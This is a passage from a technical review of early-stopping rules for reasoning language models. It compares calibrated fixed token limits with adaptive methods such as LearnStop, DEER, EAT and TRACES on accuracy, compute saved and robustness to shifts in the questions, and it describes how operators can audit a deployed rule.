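Here $\omega_t$ is the number of tokens written so far, *B* is the largest permitted length, *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, *c* sets how steeply it rises, and *s* sets where in the trace it rises. With *B* = 16,000, *s* = 0.5, *l* = 0, *u* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.0005, the threshold is 0.05 at token 2,000, 0.48 at token 8,000 and 0.84 at token 12,000. A model whose confidence stays at 0.60 would have to give up at about token 9,100.

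Wang and colleagues measure the loss from each kind of stop separately because the two can go wrong in different ways. For a confident stop, the loss is 1 if the answer is wrong. For giving up, the loss is the share of the remaining checkpoints, including the current one, at which the model's answer would have been correct. If ten checkpoints remain and the answer would have been correct at the last four, the loss is 0.4.

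Both losses differ from a count of lost answers. The first is stricter, because it also counts wrong answers that full reasoning would not have corrected. The second is more lenient, because in this example a question that the model would have solved only at the very end counts as a tenth of a loss. A 5 percent target in Conformal Thinking therefore doesn't mean that the service loses at most 5 percent of its correct answers.

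The benefit of adding a lower threshold depends on how many questions the model can't solve. Wang and colleagues tested three mixes of AIME and GPQA questions. When the model could solve three quarters of the questions, the upper threshold alone gave most of the saving. When it could solve half or fewer, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the maximum length, so adding the lower threshold saved tokens while keeping accuracy similar.

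Wang and colleagues' calibration is less convincing than their idea. They use Hoeffding's inequality with 50 questions. At an error level of 5 percent, this gives a margin of 17 points, so they can't certify a target below 17 percent even if no answers are lost. Their bound also covers only one candidate at a time, but they search over several signals and many thresholds without correcting for this. An operator who wants a lower target could keep the idea and calibrate with Learn-then-Test. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a p-value for losses between 0 and 1. For a 5 percent target, it also equals $0.95^n$ when every loss is zero, so the minimum is still 59 questions.

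### When the questions change

The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the calibration questions. To test what happens otherwise, Dong and colleagues calibrated rules on one benchmark with a 5 percent target and ran them unchanged on another, for 44 pairs of benchmarks across four models. Fixed limits and LearnStop each exceeded the target in 18 of the 44 pairs. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B.

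| Calibrated on | Run on | Lost with a fixed limit | Lost with LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | MATH-500 | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K | AQuA | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| GPQA | MATH-500 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| MATH-500 | GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Trace length explains most of this. Qwen3-8B writes an average of 1,459 reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 4,309 on MATH-500, so a limit that suits GSM8K cuts off 71 percent of the tokens on MATH-500. In the 22 pairs that went from shorter to longer traces, fixed limits exceeded the target 17 times and LearnStop 16 times. The worst case was going from GSM8K to MATH-500 with a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, where a fixed limit lost 51 percent of the answers.

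In the opposite direction, the rules nearly always stayed within the target but were too cautious. Fixed limits exceeded the target once and LearnStop exceeded it twice, but the fixed limits saved only 6.7 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for limits calibrated on the new task.

Surprisingly, LearnStop did no better than a fixed limit, even though its features vary with each question. This is probably because the classifier learned on the old task how much to rely on a given confidence or run of identical answers, and the same values are weaker evidence on harder questions.

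Repeating the calibration on the new task brought the average loss below 5 percent in all 44 pairs. The highest average loss was 3.4 percent for fixed limits and 3.6 percent for LearnStop. LearnStop stayed below 5 percent without retraining its classifier, although retraining increased the saving. With only 25 or 50 new questions, no early-stopping rule passed, so the procedure fell back to full reasoning.

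A service with mixed traffic can meet the target on average and still miss it on one kind of question. If 80 percent of the traffic is easy and loses 2 percent of its answers, the other 20 percent can lose 17 percent of its answers while the overall loss stays at 5 percent. An operator who cares about the hard questions should calibrate the threshold on them separately, which requires at least 59 questions of each kind.

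Two newer methods try to avoid recalibration. One of them, *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026), adjusts the calibration for each input. When calibrated without examples from MATH-500 and with a risk level of 0.1, it saved 67.0 percent on that benchmark, compared with 24.8 percent for a fixed calibration, and its measured error rate stayed low.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use no calibration questions at all. Their method works like a gambler who bets that the provisional answer is becoming more stable. The software measures stability by the number of identical answers in a row and compares it with its own slow-moving average. Each time stability is above the average, the gambler's wealth grows by a factor of

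$$1 + \lambda_t\,\phi_t$$

where $\phi_t$ is the difference from the average and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the wealth that the gambler bets, at most one half. The software stops the model when the wealth reaches 1/α. With α = 0.1, a bet of one half and a constant difference of 0.4, the wealth grows by 20 percent per step and passes 10 after 13 steps. If stability has no upward trend, the chance of ever reaching that level is at most α, no matter how often the software looks.

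This α limits false alarms about the trend in stability, not the error rate, because a wrong answer can become stable too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding calibration where the error rate matters. In their tests on hard mathematics, with half the tokens of full reasoning, their method scored 56.7 percent and the best version of Conformal Thinking scored 54.5. Full reasoning scored 72.6, so at that saving both methods lost far more than a 5 percent limit would allow.

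### Auditing a deployed rule

The answers that a service returns cannot show that its stopping rule has begun to lose too many. An answer counts as lost only in comparison with the one that full reasoning would have given, and the model never wrote that one. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a regular audit:

1. The operator draws a random sample of recent questions and establishes the correct answers.
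2. The model answers each question twice, once with the stopping rule and once with full reasoning.
3. The operator counts the questions that only full reasoning gets right.
4. If their share exceeds the target, or if the mix of questions has clearly changed, the operator recalibrates.

Full reasoning on 200 questions adds little compute. At 5,000 tokens per trace, it takes a million tokens, or 30 yuan at the price of qwen4-max. Establishing the correct answers usually costs far more. An operator can reduce that work by first comparing the early and full answers to each question, since stopping early can lose a correct answer only where the two differ. If they differ on fewer than 5 percent of the questions, the sample meets the target without any labelling.

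Audit results also vary by chance. If a rule loses exactly 5 percent of answers, a sample of 200 contains 10 lost answers on average, and 16 or more about 4.5 percent of the time, so 16 is a reasonable alarm level for a single audit. A rule moved from GSM8K to MATH-500 would lose about 45, well above that level. But an operator who audits weekly for 12 weeks has a 42 percent chance of at least one false alarm at that level.

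Sequential tests solve this because they stay valid however often the operator checks. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes one for models in general. The software uses the losses on labelled questions to compute a lower bound on the average risk since deployment, and it raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the permitted level. The method in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also limits false alarms over repeated checks, without assumptions about how the questions change.

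The average loss since deployment reacts slowly to a sudden change. If 3 percent of answers are lost in each of the first ten weeks and 10 percent in the eleventh, the average rises only to 3.6 percent. An operator should therefore restart the average at regular intervals, and should recalibrate the threshold when a new group of users or a new kind of question arrives, without waiting for an alarm.

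## Comparison with fixed token limits

A calibrated stopping rule is worth deploying only if it beats the simplest alternative, a single token limit for all questions, at the same risk target. A fixed limit needs no signals from the output and no training data, and it interrupts the model at most once per question. In tests by Dong and colleagues on 15 combinations of model and benchmark, calibrated fixed limits saved 20.5 percent of tokens on average, while LearnStop, their classifier with eight features, saved 22.7 percent. A paper that compares its rule only with full reasoning may therefore attribute savings to its rule that a fixed limit would also achieve.

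### Four kinds of fixed limit

Researchers use "fixed limit" for four different things, and the choice can change the result of a comparison.

The crudest way to apply a fixed token limit is *clipping*, which cuts the text at the limit and counts a missing answer as wrong. Brown and colleagues capped Qwen3-4B's responses on MATH-500 at 2,560 tokens, and 35.9 percent were correct. Accuracy rose to 80.8 percent when they also prompted the model for a final answer whenever a response hit the cap. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from missing answers, not from shorter reasoning.

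Clipping can also distort comparisons between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to reason concisely and compares them with much larger ones at similar average lengths. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.7 percent over four mathematics benchmarks with 1,476 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.4 percent with 1,586. But the small models could write up to 8,192 tokens, while several of the large ones seem to have been capped at about 2,048. On AIME, Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and solved none of the problems, so every response probably hit the cap before it reached an answer. Qwen3-4B, before any extra training, solved 30 percent of the same problems, averaging 7,683 tokens. The AIME comparison mainly shows that 2,048 tokens are too few for these problems.

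A *forced answer at the limit* avoids missing answers. Researchers usually try several limits this way and plot accuracy against average length.

A *calibrated limit* is the shortest length that passes calibration at the risk target. The lengths tested should be closely spaced. Dong and colleagues tested every 128 tokens up to 1,024 and every 256 beyond that. When they tested only LearnStop's 14 checkpoints, the limit saved 2.7 points less on average and up to 7.0 points less, because the shortest checkpoint that passed was often longer than necessary. Using only those checkpoints would have overstated LearnStop's lead on mathematics with the Qwen3 models by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

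Some researchers cut every finished trace at a *fixed fraction* of its length, as Yang and colleagues did when they forced answers after a fifth of the reasoning steps. This is useful for measuring when answers settle, but a service can't do it while the model is still reasoning. In the ages problem, half of the trace is 530 tokens, but nobody can know that until the model stops at 1,060.

### Fifteen settings at a 5 percent risk target

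Dong and colleagues made the most careful comparison with calibrated limits. They tested two Qwen3 models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on five benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. For each combination, they randomly split the questions in half 50 times. Each time, they used one half to choose the passing limit and the passing LearnStop threshold that used the least compute, then measured both on the other half. The table gives the average percentage of tokens saved when checks reuse the cached reasoning. "Four signals" refers to simple rules that are each based on one sign. The last column is LearnStop's lead over the limit in percentage points.

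| Benchmark and model | Fixed limit | Four signals | LearnStop | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 34.1 | 19.8 | 45.7 | +11.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6 | 38.5 | 50.6 | +17.0 |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-7B | 16.5 | 3.1 | 8.2 | −8.2 |
| GSM8K, R1-Llama-8B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7 | 8.1 | 25.2 | +11.5 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3 | 10.2 | 28.7 | +10.4 |
| MATH-500, R1-Qwen-7B | 22.9 | 9.7 | 18.8 | −4.1 |
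| MATH-500, R1-Llama-8B | 21.2 | 9.4 | 14.9 | −6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 31.1 | 16.6 | 26.0 | −5.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 25.6 | 19.2 | −14.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen-7B | 24.2 | 12.8 | 19.8 | −4.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2 | 16.5 | 23.9 | −6.3 |
| AQuA, Qwen3-8B | 18.7 | 9.0 | 29.1 | +10.4 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 2.1 | 11.0 | +7.0 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 6.1 | 19.2 | +14.6 |

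LearnStop saved more compute than fixed token limits in seven settings and less in eight. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, it saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more, with accuracy 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, it saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less with all four models.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. In six of the 15 settings, the lead did not keep the same sign throughout the middle 95 percent of the splits. When Dong and colleagues sampled new traces, the lead stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K but ranged from −5.2 to +3.4 for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro. LearnStop's 14.6-point lead on GPQA with Qwen3-32B came with a larger loss of answers, 1.8 percent compared with 1.0 percent for the limit. At equal losses, that lead would shrink to about 3.7 points. On mathematics with Qwen3, the same adjustment leaves a lead of 8.2 to 17.0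 points.

Dong and colleagues jointly calibrated stopping rules based on four signals: confidence in the provisional answer, its entropy, the number of identical answers in a row, and a sudden jump in confidence. Of the rules that passed, they deployed the one that used the least compute. This rule saved 12.5 percent of compute on average and did worse than the fixed limit in 13 of 15 settings. The rule that counts identical answers did worse in 14 when tested alone.

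The signals probably trailed the fixed limit because of the risk target. A signal that is sometimes strong for a wrong answer can meet a 5 percent target only with a strict threshold, and then it stops few questions early. Testing four signals together also makes it harder for each to pass, since each gets a quarter of the error level. The checks themselves can't explain the gap, because checking at all 14 points added only 0.8 to 7.2 percent to the reasoning tokens. But a looser target did not help much. When 15 percent of answers could be lost, the four signals still trailed the limit in 12 of 15 settings, and the three exceptions were all on GSM8K.

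### Why a fixed limit can save more

A limit shortens every long trace, including those that end in a wrong answer, and shortening these can't lose a correct answer. A rule that waits for a settled or confident answer tends to let them run. Suppose a service receives these four questions:

| Question | Length of full trace | Answer settles at | Answer after full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | Right |
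| B | 1,500 | 900 | Right |
| C | 2,000 | 1,400 | Right |
| D | 8,000 | Never | Wrong |

A limit of 2,000 tokens cuts the total from 12,500 to 6,500, a saving of 48 percent, without losing accuracy. A perfect detector of settled answers would stop A, B and C earlier but let D run to its end, so it would use 10,900 tokens and save only 13 percent, even if its checks took no compute.

The result reverses if we add a question E, which the model answers correctly in 7,500 tokens after settling on the answer at 7,000. A fixed limit that loses no accuracy must then be at least 7,000 tokens, so it saves at most 7.5 percent. The detector saves 10.5 percent because it can still stop the easy questions early.

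Dong and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On MMLU-Pro, full reasoning gets 18 to 41 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 8 percent on mathematics with Qwen3. Cutting short the traces that end in wrong answers contributed 12.3 to 19.8 points to the fixed limit's saving on MMLU-Pro and 8.0 to 16.2 points to LearnStop's. This difference accounts for about four fifths of the limit's lead with Qwen3-8B but only two fifths with Qwen3-32B, where the limit also saved more than LearnStop on questions that the model solves.

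Wrongly answered problems matter more for the distilled Qwen model on MATH-500. The model gets 12 percent of the problems wrong, and 14.4 of the 22.9 points the token limit saved came from those problems. On the problems the model solves, LearnStop saved more than the limit, 14.6 points against 8.5.

GPQA is closer to the example with question E because some correct answers arrive very late. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models solve, the correct answer settles only after 5,835 to 7,524 tokens, compared with 2,048 to 3,072 on MMLU-Pro. A limit long enough to keep the late GPQA answers shortens little else. It saved less than 5 percent, even though full reasoning gets 37 to 38 percent of the questions wrong, which should favour the limit.

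The subject of the questions matters less than these two properties. Even on MMLU-Pro's mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering questions, the fixed token limit saved more compute than LearnStop for three of the four models.

The two distilled models are a special case on GSM8K because they write fewer than 200 reasoning tokens and then solve the problem in their response. When Dong and colleagues used that response as the full-reasoning answer, LearnStop overtook the fixed token limit with both models, at 19.6 percent against 9.4 percent for one and 6.9 percent against 5.2 percent for the other. LearnStop's lead on mathematics with Qwen3 barely changed and was 12.3 to 17.6 points.

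### How the risk target and the price of checks reverse the ranking

An operator who accepts more lost answers may need a different method. The table gives LearnStop's lead over the fixed token limit, in percentage points, at four risk targets.

| Benchmark and model | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | +17.0 | +18.3 | +20.5 | +13.2 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | +14.6 | +9.5 | +1.6 | −3.6 |
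| AQuA, Qwen3-8B | +10.4 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-7B | −8.2 | −1.4 | +4.7 | +10.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | −14.3 | −3.9 | −4.4 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500, R1-Llama-8B | −6.2 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −2.6 |

LearnStop did better than the fixed token limit at every target in four settings, all of them mathematics with Qwen3, and the limit did better at every target in three. In the other eight settings, the better method changed at least once between the 5 and 20 percent targets.

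On GPQA and AQuA, a looser target helps the fixed limit more than it helps LearnStop, because the operator can give up the questions answered correctly only late in the trace, which had required a long limit. Between the 5 and 20 percent targets, the limit's saving grew by 51.1 points on average, compared with 36.6 for LearnStop. On GSM8K with the distilled Qwen model, the limit's saving stayed at 17.7 percent from the 10 percent target on, probably because the traces average only 189 tokens and the list of limits has none between 0 and 128.

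Charging for re-sent text favours the fixed limit, which needs only one check, while LearnStop checks at all 14 points. The next table shows the percentage saved with Qwen3-32B at the three prices for re-sent text that Dong and colleagues use, each given as a fraction of the price of an output token.

| Price of re-sent text | GSM8K, limit | GSM8K, LearnStop | MMLU-Pro, limit | MMLU-Pro, LearnStop |
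|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own server with cache) | 33.6 | 50.6 | 33.4 | 19.2 |
| 0.025 (discounted stored text) | 32.6 | 44.5 | 32.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 (full input price) | 23.6 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 |

At the highest price, the fixed limit was the better choice in all 15 settings. A customer of a pay-per-token API therefore can't determine which method is cheaper from a comparison made on a server with a cache.

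### Comparisons that favour adaptive stopping

Most results that favour adaptive stopping come from mathematics and compare it with forcing an answer at fixed token limits that were not calibrated to a risk target. Some of the advantages are large and look real, but they are little evidence of how adaptive stopping would compare on workloads where a calibrated limit does well.

The clearest comparison is for Settle, the method that trains the model to stop. Brown and colleagues ran the original Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 with six caps on response length and asked for an answer whenever a response hit the cap. The table compares these caps with Settle at two settings of its training weight *w* and two methods that leave the model unchanged. All accuracies include forced answers at the cap.

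| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2,048 | 1,950 | 78.0 |
| Cap of 3,072 | 2,624 | 83.8 |
| Cap of 4,096 | 3,115 | 87.7 |
| Cap of 6,144 | 3,781 | 91.6 |
| Cap of 8,192 | 4,198 | 93.5 |
| Cap of 16,384 | 4,869 | 95.7 |
| Settle, *w* = 0.25 | 2,356 | 93.7 |
| Settle, *w* = 0.10 | 2,904 | 94.7 |
| DEER, with up to 100 checks | 3,153 | 94.8 |
| Separate controller reading activations | 4,038 | 91.2 |

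Settle scored 94.73 percent with 2,904 tokens, while the 4,096-token cap scored 87.70 percent with 3,115. DEER, which needs no training, was 7 points more accurate than that cap with almost the same number of tokens. But an adaptive method can lose to a fixed limit, even on mathematics. The controller used more tokens than the 6,144-token cap and was slightly less accurate.

Part of the gap may arise because the model writes a full response after Settle or DEER ends the reasoning, and can still finish a calculation there. When a response is cut at the cap, the model is only prompted for the final answer.

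These caps agree well with the calibrated limits of Dong and colleagues. Compared with the longest cap, the 8,192 cap saves 14 percent and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, and the 6,144 cap saves 22 percent and lowers accuracy by 4.1 points. A limit held to a 5 percent target would fall in this range. Dong and colleagues' limits saved 14 and 18 percent on the same benchmark with two larger Qwen3 models. The two studies' results for fixed limits differ much less than their headline results suggest, and both studies favour adaptive stopping on MATH-500 with Qwen3 models.

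The results for DEER and the single signals are harder to reconcile. On MATH-500, DEER saved about a third of the tokens and lost 1 point of accuracy, while the four single signals, including confidence, saved 8 to 10 percent with Qwen3 and did worse than the fixed limit. DEER checks at hesitation words instead of at fixed token counts, and it returns a full response instead of a short answer. Dong and colleagues also say they did not reproduce the original systems. Their result shows that a single signal at fixed checkpoints is weak under a strict risk target, but it doesn't establish how a calibrated DEER would compare with a fixed limit.

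Settle is a fine-tuned model, so its lead doesn't show that a run-time rule would do as well. Dong and colleagues tested another retrained model, AdaptThink-7B, which learned to skip reasoning on easy questions. They compared it with a calibrated limit on R1-Qwen-7B, the model it was trained from.

| Benchmark | Tokens saved by AdaptThink | Tokens saved by a calibrated limit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.4% | 9.4% |
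| MATH-500 | 56.3% | 24.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.6% | 28.5% |

AdaptThink was also slightly more accurate than the original model on the two mathematics benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the original model answered correctly and AdaptThink incorrectly on 9.5 percent of all questions, almost twice the loss allowed under the token limit. Retraining seems to work better than a token limit on mathematics, but this advantage may not hold for questions that the model often gets wrong.

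#### EAT

EAT, short for entropy after the end-of-thinking marker, is a run-time rule that Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) introduced in *EAT*. At the end of each paragraph, the software appends the marker to a copy of the trace, usually with the words "Final answer:". It then computes the entropy $E_n$ of the next token only, without generating an answer. The rule looks for the point where this entropy stops changing. It keeps a moving average $M_n$ and a moving variance $V_n$:

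$$M_n = (1-\alpha)M_{n-1} + \alpha E_n, \qquad V_n = (1-\alpha)V_{n-1} + \alpha (E_n - M_n)^2$$

The software stops the model when the variance of the entropy, corrected for its starting value of zero, falls below a threshold δ. With α = 0.2, each new paragraph gets a weight of one fifth. Suppose the average entropy is 0.10, the variance is 0.004 and the threshold is 0.001. If the entropy stays at 0.10, the variance shrinks by a fifth per paragraph and falls below the threshold after seven paragraphs. If the entropy jumps to 0.60 in the next paragraph, the variance rises to 0.035 and the model continues.

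EntroCut stops when the entropy after the marker is low, while EAT stops when it is steady. A check takes about as much compute as generating one extra token, so EAT avoids the compute needed for provisional answers. In a test on MATH-500, EAT did about as well as a confidence score computed from five answer tokens.

Wang and colleagues compared EAT with fixed limits from 250 to 10,000 tokens, in steps of 250, after which the model had to stop reasoning and give a full response. They estimated accuracy from many sampled answers at each stopping point, which removes much of the noise in small benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12 to 22 percent fewer tokens without losing accuracy. It also worked when a smaller model was used to determine from a larger model's trace when to stop it. This was done with a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with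 a local 4-billion-parameter model for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose raw trace was still visible. The latter saved at least a minute on each of the first three AIME 2025 problems.

For their GPQA results, Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answers correctly at least 80 percent of the time by the end of its reasoning. On the full set of questions, EAT had no advantage over a fixed limit. When the model can't solve a question, its entropy often never stabilizes, so the reasoning runs to the maximum of 10,000 tokens. The researchers note that a fixed limit is better for such questions. Their filter therefore removed the questions on which a fixed limit saves the most, the same kind that gave it much of its advantage on MMLU-Pro. A live service can't filter this way because it doesn't know in advance which questions the model will fail.

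#### Results near parity

Other comparisons show little or no advantage over a fixed limit. Dong and colleagues' classifier, which reads Qwen3-8B's internal activations, saved about as much as the limit on MATH-500 (14.1 percent against 13.7) but less on MMLU-Pro (18.9 percent against 31.1). EntroCut, with its larger model, did only slightly better than a fixed length on AIME 2025.

*TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small text classifier to label each paragraph of the reasoning trace. Restating the problem or recalling a definition counts as constructive, and verifying or concluding counts as evaluative. The software computes the constructive share of the two groups combined and stops the model when that share has been at or below a threshold for five paragraphs in a row. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and a trace has 12 constructive paragraphs, the share falls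 to 0.6 at the eighth evaluative paragraph, and the model stops four paragraphs later if those are also evaluative.

TRACES saved 20 to 50 percent of the tokens on standard benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a harder competition set, savings were smaller and accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points. Against fixed limits, Belkhiter and colleagues claim only "competitive performance at matched token-count", which suggests that TRACES roughly matched them rather than beat them. They consider prompts that ask for brevity a fairer baseline, because a fixed limit requires knowing the right budget in advance, but a calibration sample can supply that budget. Some of the prompts also came close to TRACES. On GSM8K with the distilled Llama model, TRACES scored 79 percent at a saving of about 42 percent, and two of the prompts scored 77.5 and 75.4 percent at roughly the same saving.

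### Testing both on the same questions

An operator can calibrate fixed limits and a learned rule together and deploy whichever uses less compute. When Dong and colleagues did this with cached checks, the selected method saved 23.7 percent of compute on average, slightly more than always using the limit or always using LearnStop, the learned rule. The larger benefit was avoiding big shortfalls in individual settings. Always using the limit fell up to 17.0 points short of the better method, and always using LearnStop fell up to 14.3 points short. The selected method fell at most 3.6 points short in 14 of the 15 settings.

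The exception was GPQA with Qwen3-32B, where only 99 questions were available for calibration. In most of the calibration samples, LearnStop's best thresholds lost one answer. That loss is acceptable when LearnStop uses the full error level, but not when it shares the level with the fixed limits. The selected method saved 7.6 percent, while LearnStop alone would have saved 19.2 percent.

A version of LearnStop that also stopped the model at a fixed token limit saved 5.5 points less on average than the better of LearnStop and a fixed limit used separately. The combined version had only five limits to choose from, and the error level had to be split among its six families of rules.

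Unlike a fixed limit, LearnStop also needs labelled training questions. In the seven settings where LearnStop leads, the extra tokens it saved matched those used to generate the full training set after 2,170 to 5,210 requests. With a set of 50 questions, this took 330 to 1,480 requests. Training on 50 questions preserved 15.0 points of LearnStop's 17.0-point lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but less than half of its lead in four of the seven settings.

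These figures exclude the cost of writing and checking the correct answers to the 500 training questions. On traffic like GSM8K with Qwen3-32B and cached checks, the selected method saves about 460 million tokens per million requests, and the fixed limit saves about 315 million. At the price of qwen4-max, the extra 145 million tokens would be worth 4,350 yuan, and the answers could easily cost more than that.

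## Accuracy lost on mathematics, science, code and factual questions

Most of the accuracy losses reported so far are on mathematics, and many were measured by researchers testing their own method on models they had tuned it for. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten published methods on five recent open-weight models, adding programming and factual questions. Averaged over the models, nine of the ten methods were less accurate than full reasoning in every area where they were tested.

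### One stored trace for ten methods

A model that answers the same question twice writes two different traces, so one method can beat another by luck. To limit this, Nguyen and colleagues let each model reason to the end, with a cap of 32,768 tokens, then stored the trace and replayed it to all ten methods. Whenever a method called for a check, the software generated a short trial answer, and the method used as much of it as its rule needed. When a method stopped the reasoning, the model wrote a separate response, which the researchers graded. They counted the tokens in the reasoning, the response and the checks.

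The comparison leaves out methods like NoWait, which bans hesitation words, because a replay gives the same stopping points as a live run only if the method doesn't change the trace.

Five of the eight benchmarks cover mathematics and science: GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2026, GPQA and part of MMLU-Pro. LiveCodeBench has 1,055 programming problems. The factual questions come from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, and HaluEval, in which the model judges whether a text contains invented claims. Each benchmark counts equally within its area, so the 30 problems from AIME 2026 count as much as the 2,406 from MMLU-Pro.

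The table averages the published accuracies over the five models, in percent. A dash means that the comparison on code leaves the method out.

| Method | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 76.3 | 45.2 | 58.3 |
| No reasoning | 38.6 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Statistical Early Stopping | 76.5 | 45.4 | 58.3 |
| PUMA | 70.7 | – | 56.7 |
| DEER | 70.0 | 42.4 | 55.3 |
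| EntroCut | 70.0 | 37.0 | 55.2 |
| Answer Convergence | 68.3 | – | 56.8 |
| Dynasor | 59.8 | – | 55.3 |
| DTSR (variant) | 57.6 | 35.0 | 54.8 |
| CoDE-Stop | 56.0 | 34.5 | 54.6 |
| Thought Calibration | 50.7 | 37.0 | 52.3 |
| TERMINATOR | 44.9 | 35.5 | 46.1 |

With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science, full reasoning was 82.4 percent accurate. Statistical Early Stopping matched that but saved very little compute, while DEER scored 77.3 percent and CoDE-Stop 60.1 percent. No method in the comparison saved much compute while keeping the accuracy of full reasoning.

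On programming problems, the effect of early stopping on accuracy depends heavily on the model. With gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 52.8 percent, slightly above the 51.0 percent for full reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, DEER scored 44.5 percent, compared with 53.0 percent for full reasoning, and EntroCut lost 14.5 points.

Factual questions are the worst case for early stopping because reasoning adds only 5 points on average. Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4 percent with no reasoning and 56.9 with full reasoning. DEER brought it down to 46.5 percent and EntroCut to 45.9, so stopping partway was less accurate than either alternative and used more tokens than not reasoning. Seven of the ten methods scored below no reasoning with this model, and seven did with Qwen3.5-9B. One possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that DEER and EntroCut check at words such as "wait" and "but", just after the model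 has started rechecking its first answer, and stopping there may leave the recheck unfinished. However, DEER raised R1-Qwen3-8B from 54.0 to 56.5 percent. An operator with many factual questions should test no reasoning before testing any stopping rule.

### TITE, a score for accuracy and tokens together

TITE is the efficiency score by which Nguyen and colleagues chose among the voting rules, and its full name is Target-Integrated Token Efficiency. It asks how many tokens per question a method needs to reach a given accuracy, compared with a hindsight oracle that knows the correct answers:

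$$\text{TITE} = \int_0^1 \min\left(1, \frac{C_H(q)}{C_m(q)}\right) dq$$

Here *q* is a target between the accuracy without reasoning (*q* = 0) and the oracle's accuracy (*q* = 1). $C_m(q)$ is the smallest token limit per question at which the method reaches that target, counting only correct answers given within the limit, and $C_H(q)$ is the same for the oracle. A target that the method never reaches counts as zero.

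Suppose the model answers one of four questions correctly without reasoning. The table lists how many tokens the model used for each correct answer, from fewest to most.

| | 1st correct answer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 600 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Method | 900 | 1,600 | 4,800 | None |

The targets run from one correct answer to four. For the second correct answer the ratio is 800/1,600, or 0.5. For the third it is 1,200/4,800, or 0.25, and for the fourth it is 0. The score is the average, 0.25.

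TITE does not count tokens spent on wrong answers. The method could have written 30,000 tokens on the fourth question before failing, and the score would still be 0.25. Cutting short the traces that end in wrong answers therefore does not improve the score, although much of the saving from fixed limits comes from those traces. TITE is useful for comparing how many tokens methods use to reach their correct answers, but an operator who wants to know the total compute needs the token counts.

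With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science, Statistical Early Stopping scored 0.191. Full reasoning would probably score about the same, since this method hardly shortens the traces. DEER and EntroCut scored about twice as high because they used far fewer tokens to reach their correct answers. PUMA was more accurate than either but scored lower, at 0.278. The highest score in any area was 0.468. On code, the best score was below 0.15 for four of the five models, and on factual questions with Qwen3.5-9B, the best score was 0.006.

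### What a perfect stop would gain

The oracle in the audit tries 12 reasoning lengths between 512 and 32,768 tokens on every question and keeps the shortest that gives a correct answer. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science, its accuracy is 89.4 percent, 7 points above full reasoning, with fewer tokens. The gain comes from questions that the model answers correctly at some point and then gets wrong.

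Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this *harmful overthinking*. They distinguish it from *verbose overthinking*, in which the model keeps writing after reaching a correct answer but still ends with it. To measure both, they cut each trace at every line break, forced an answer, and recorded where the first correct one appeared. Song and colleagues did the same at every sentence boundary before designing ThinkBrake. The table compares full reasoning with stopping at the best point in hindsight.

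| Model and benchmark | Stops tried per trace | Full reasoning | Best stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics and science | 12 lengths | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MATH-500 | Every sentence | 95.3 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | Every sentence | 76.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | Every line | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | Every line | 58.3 | 91.7 |

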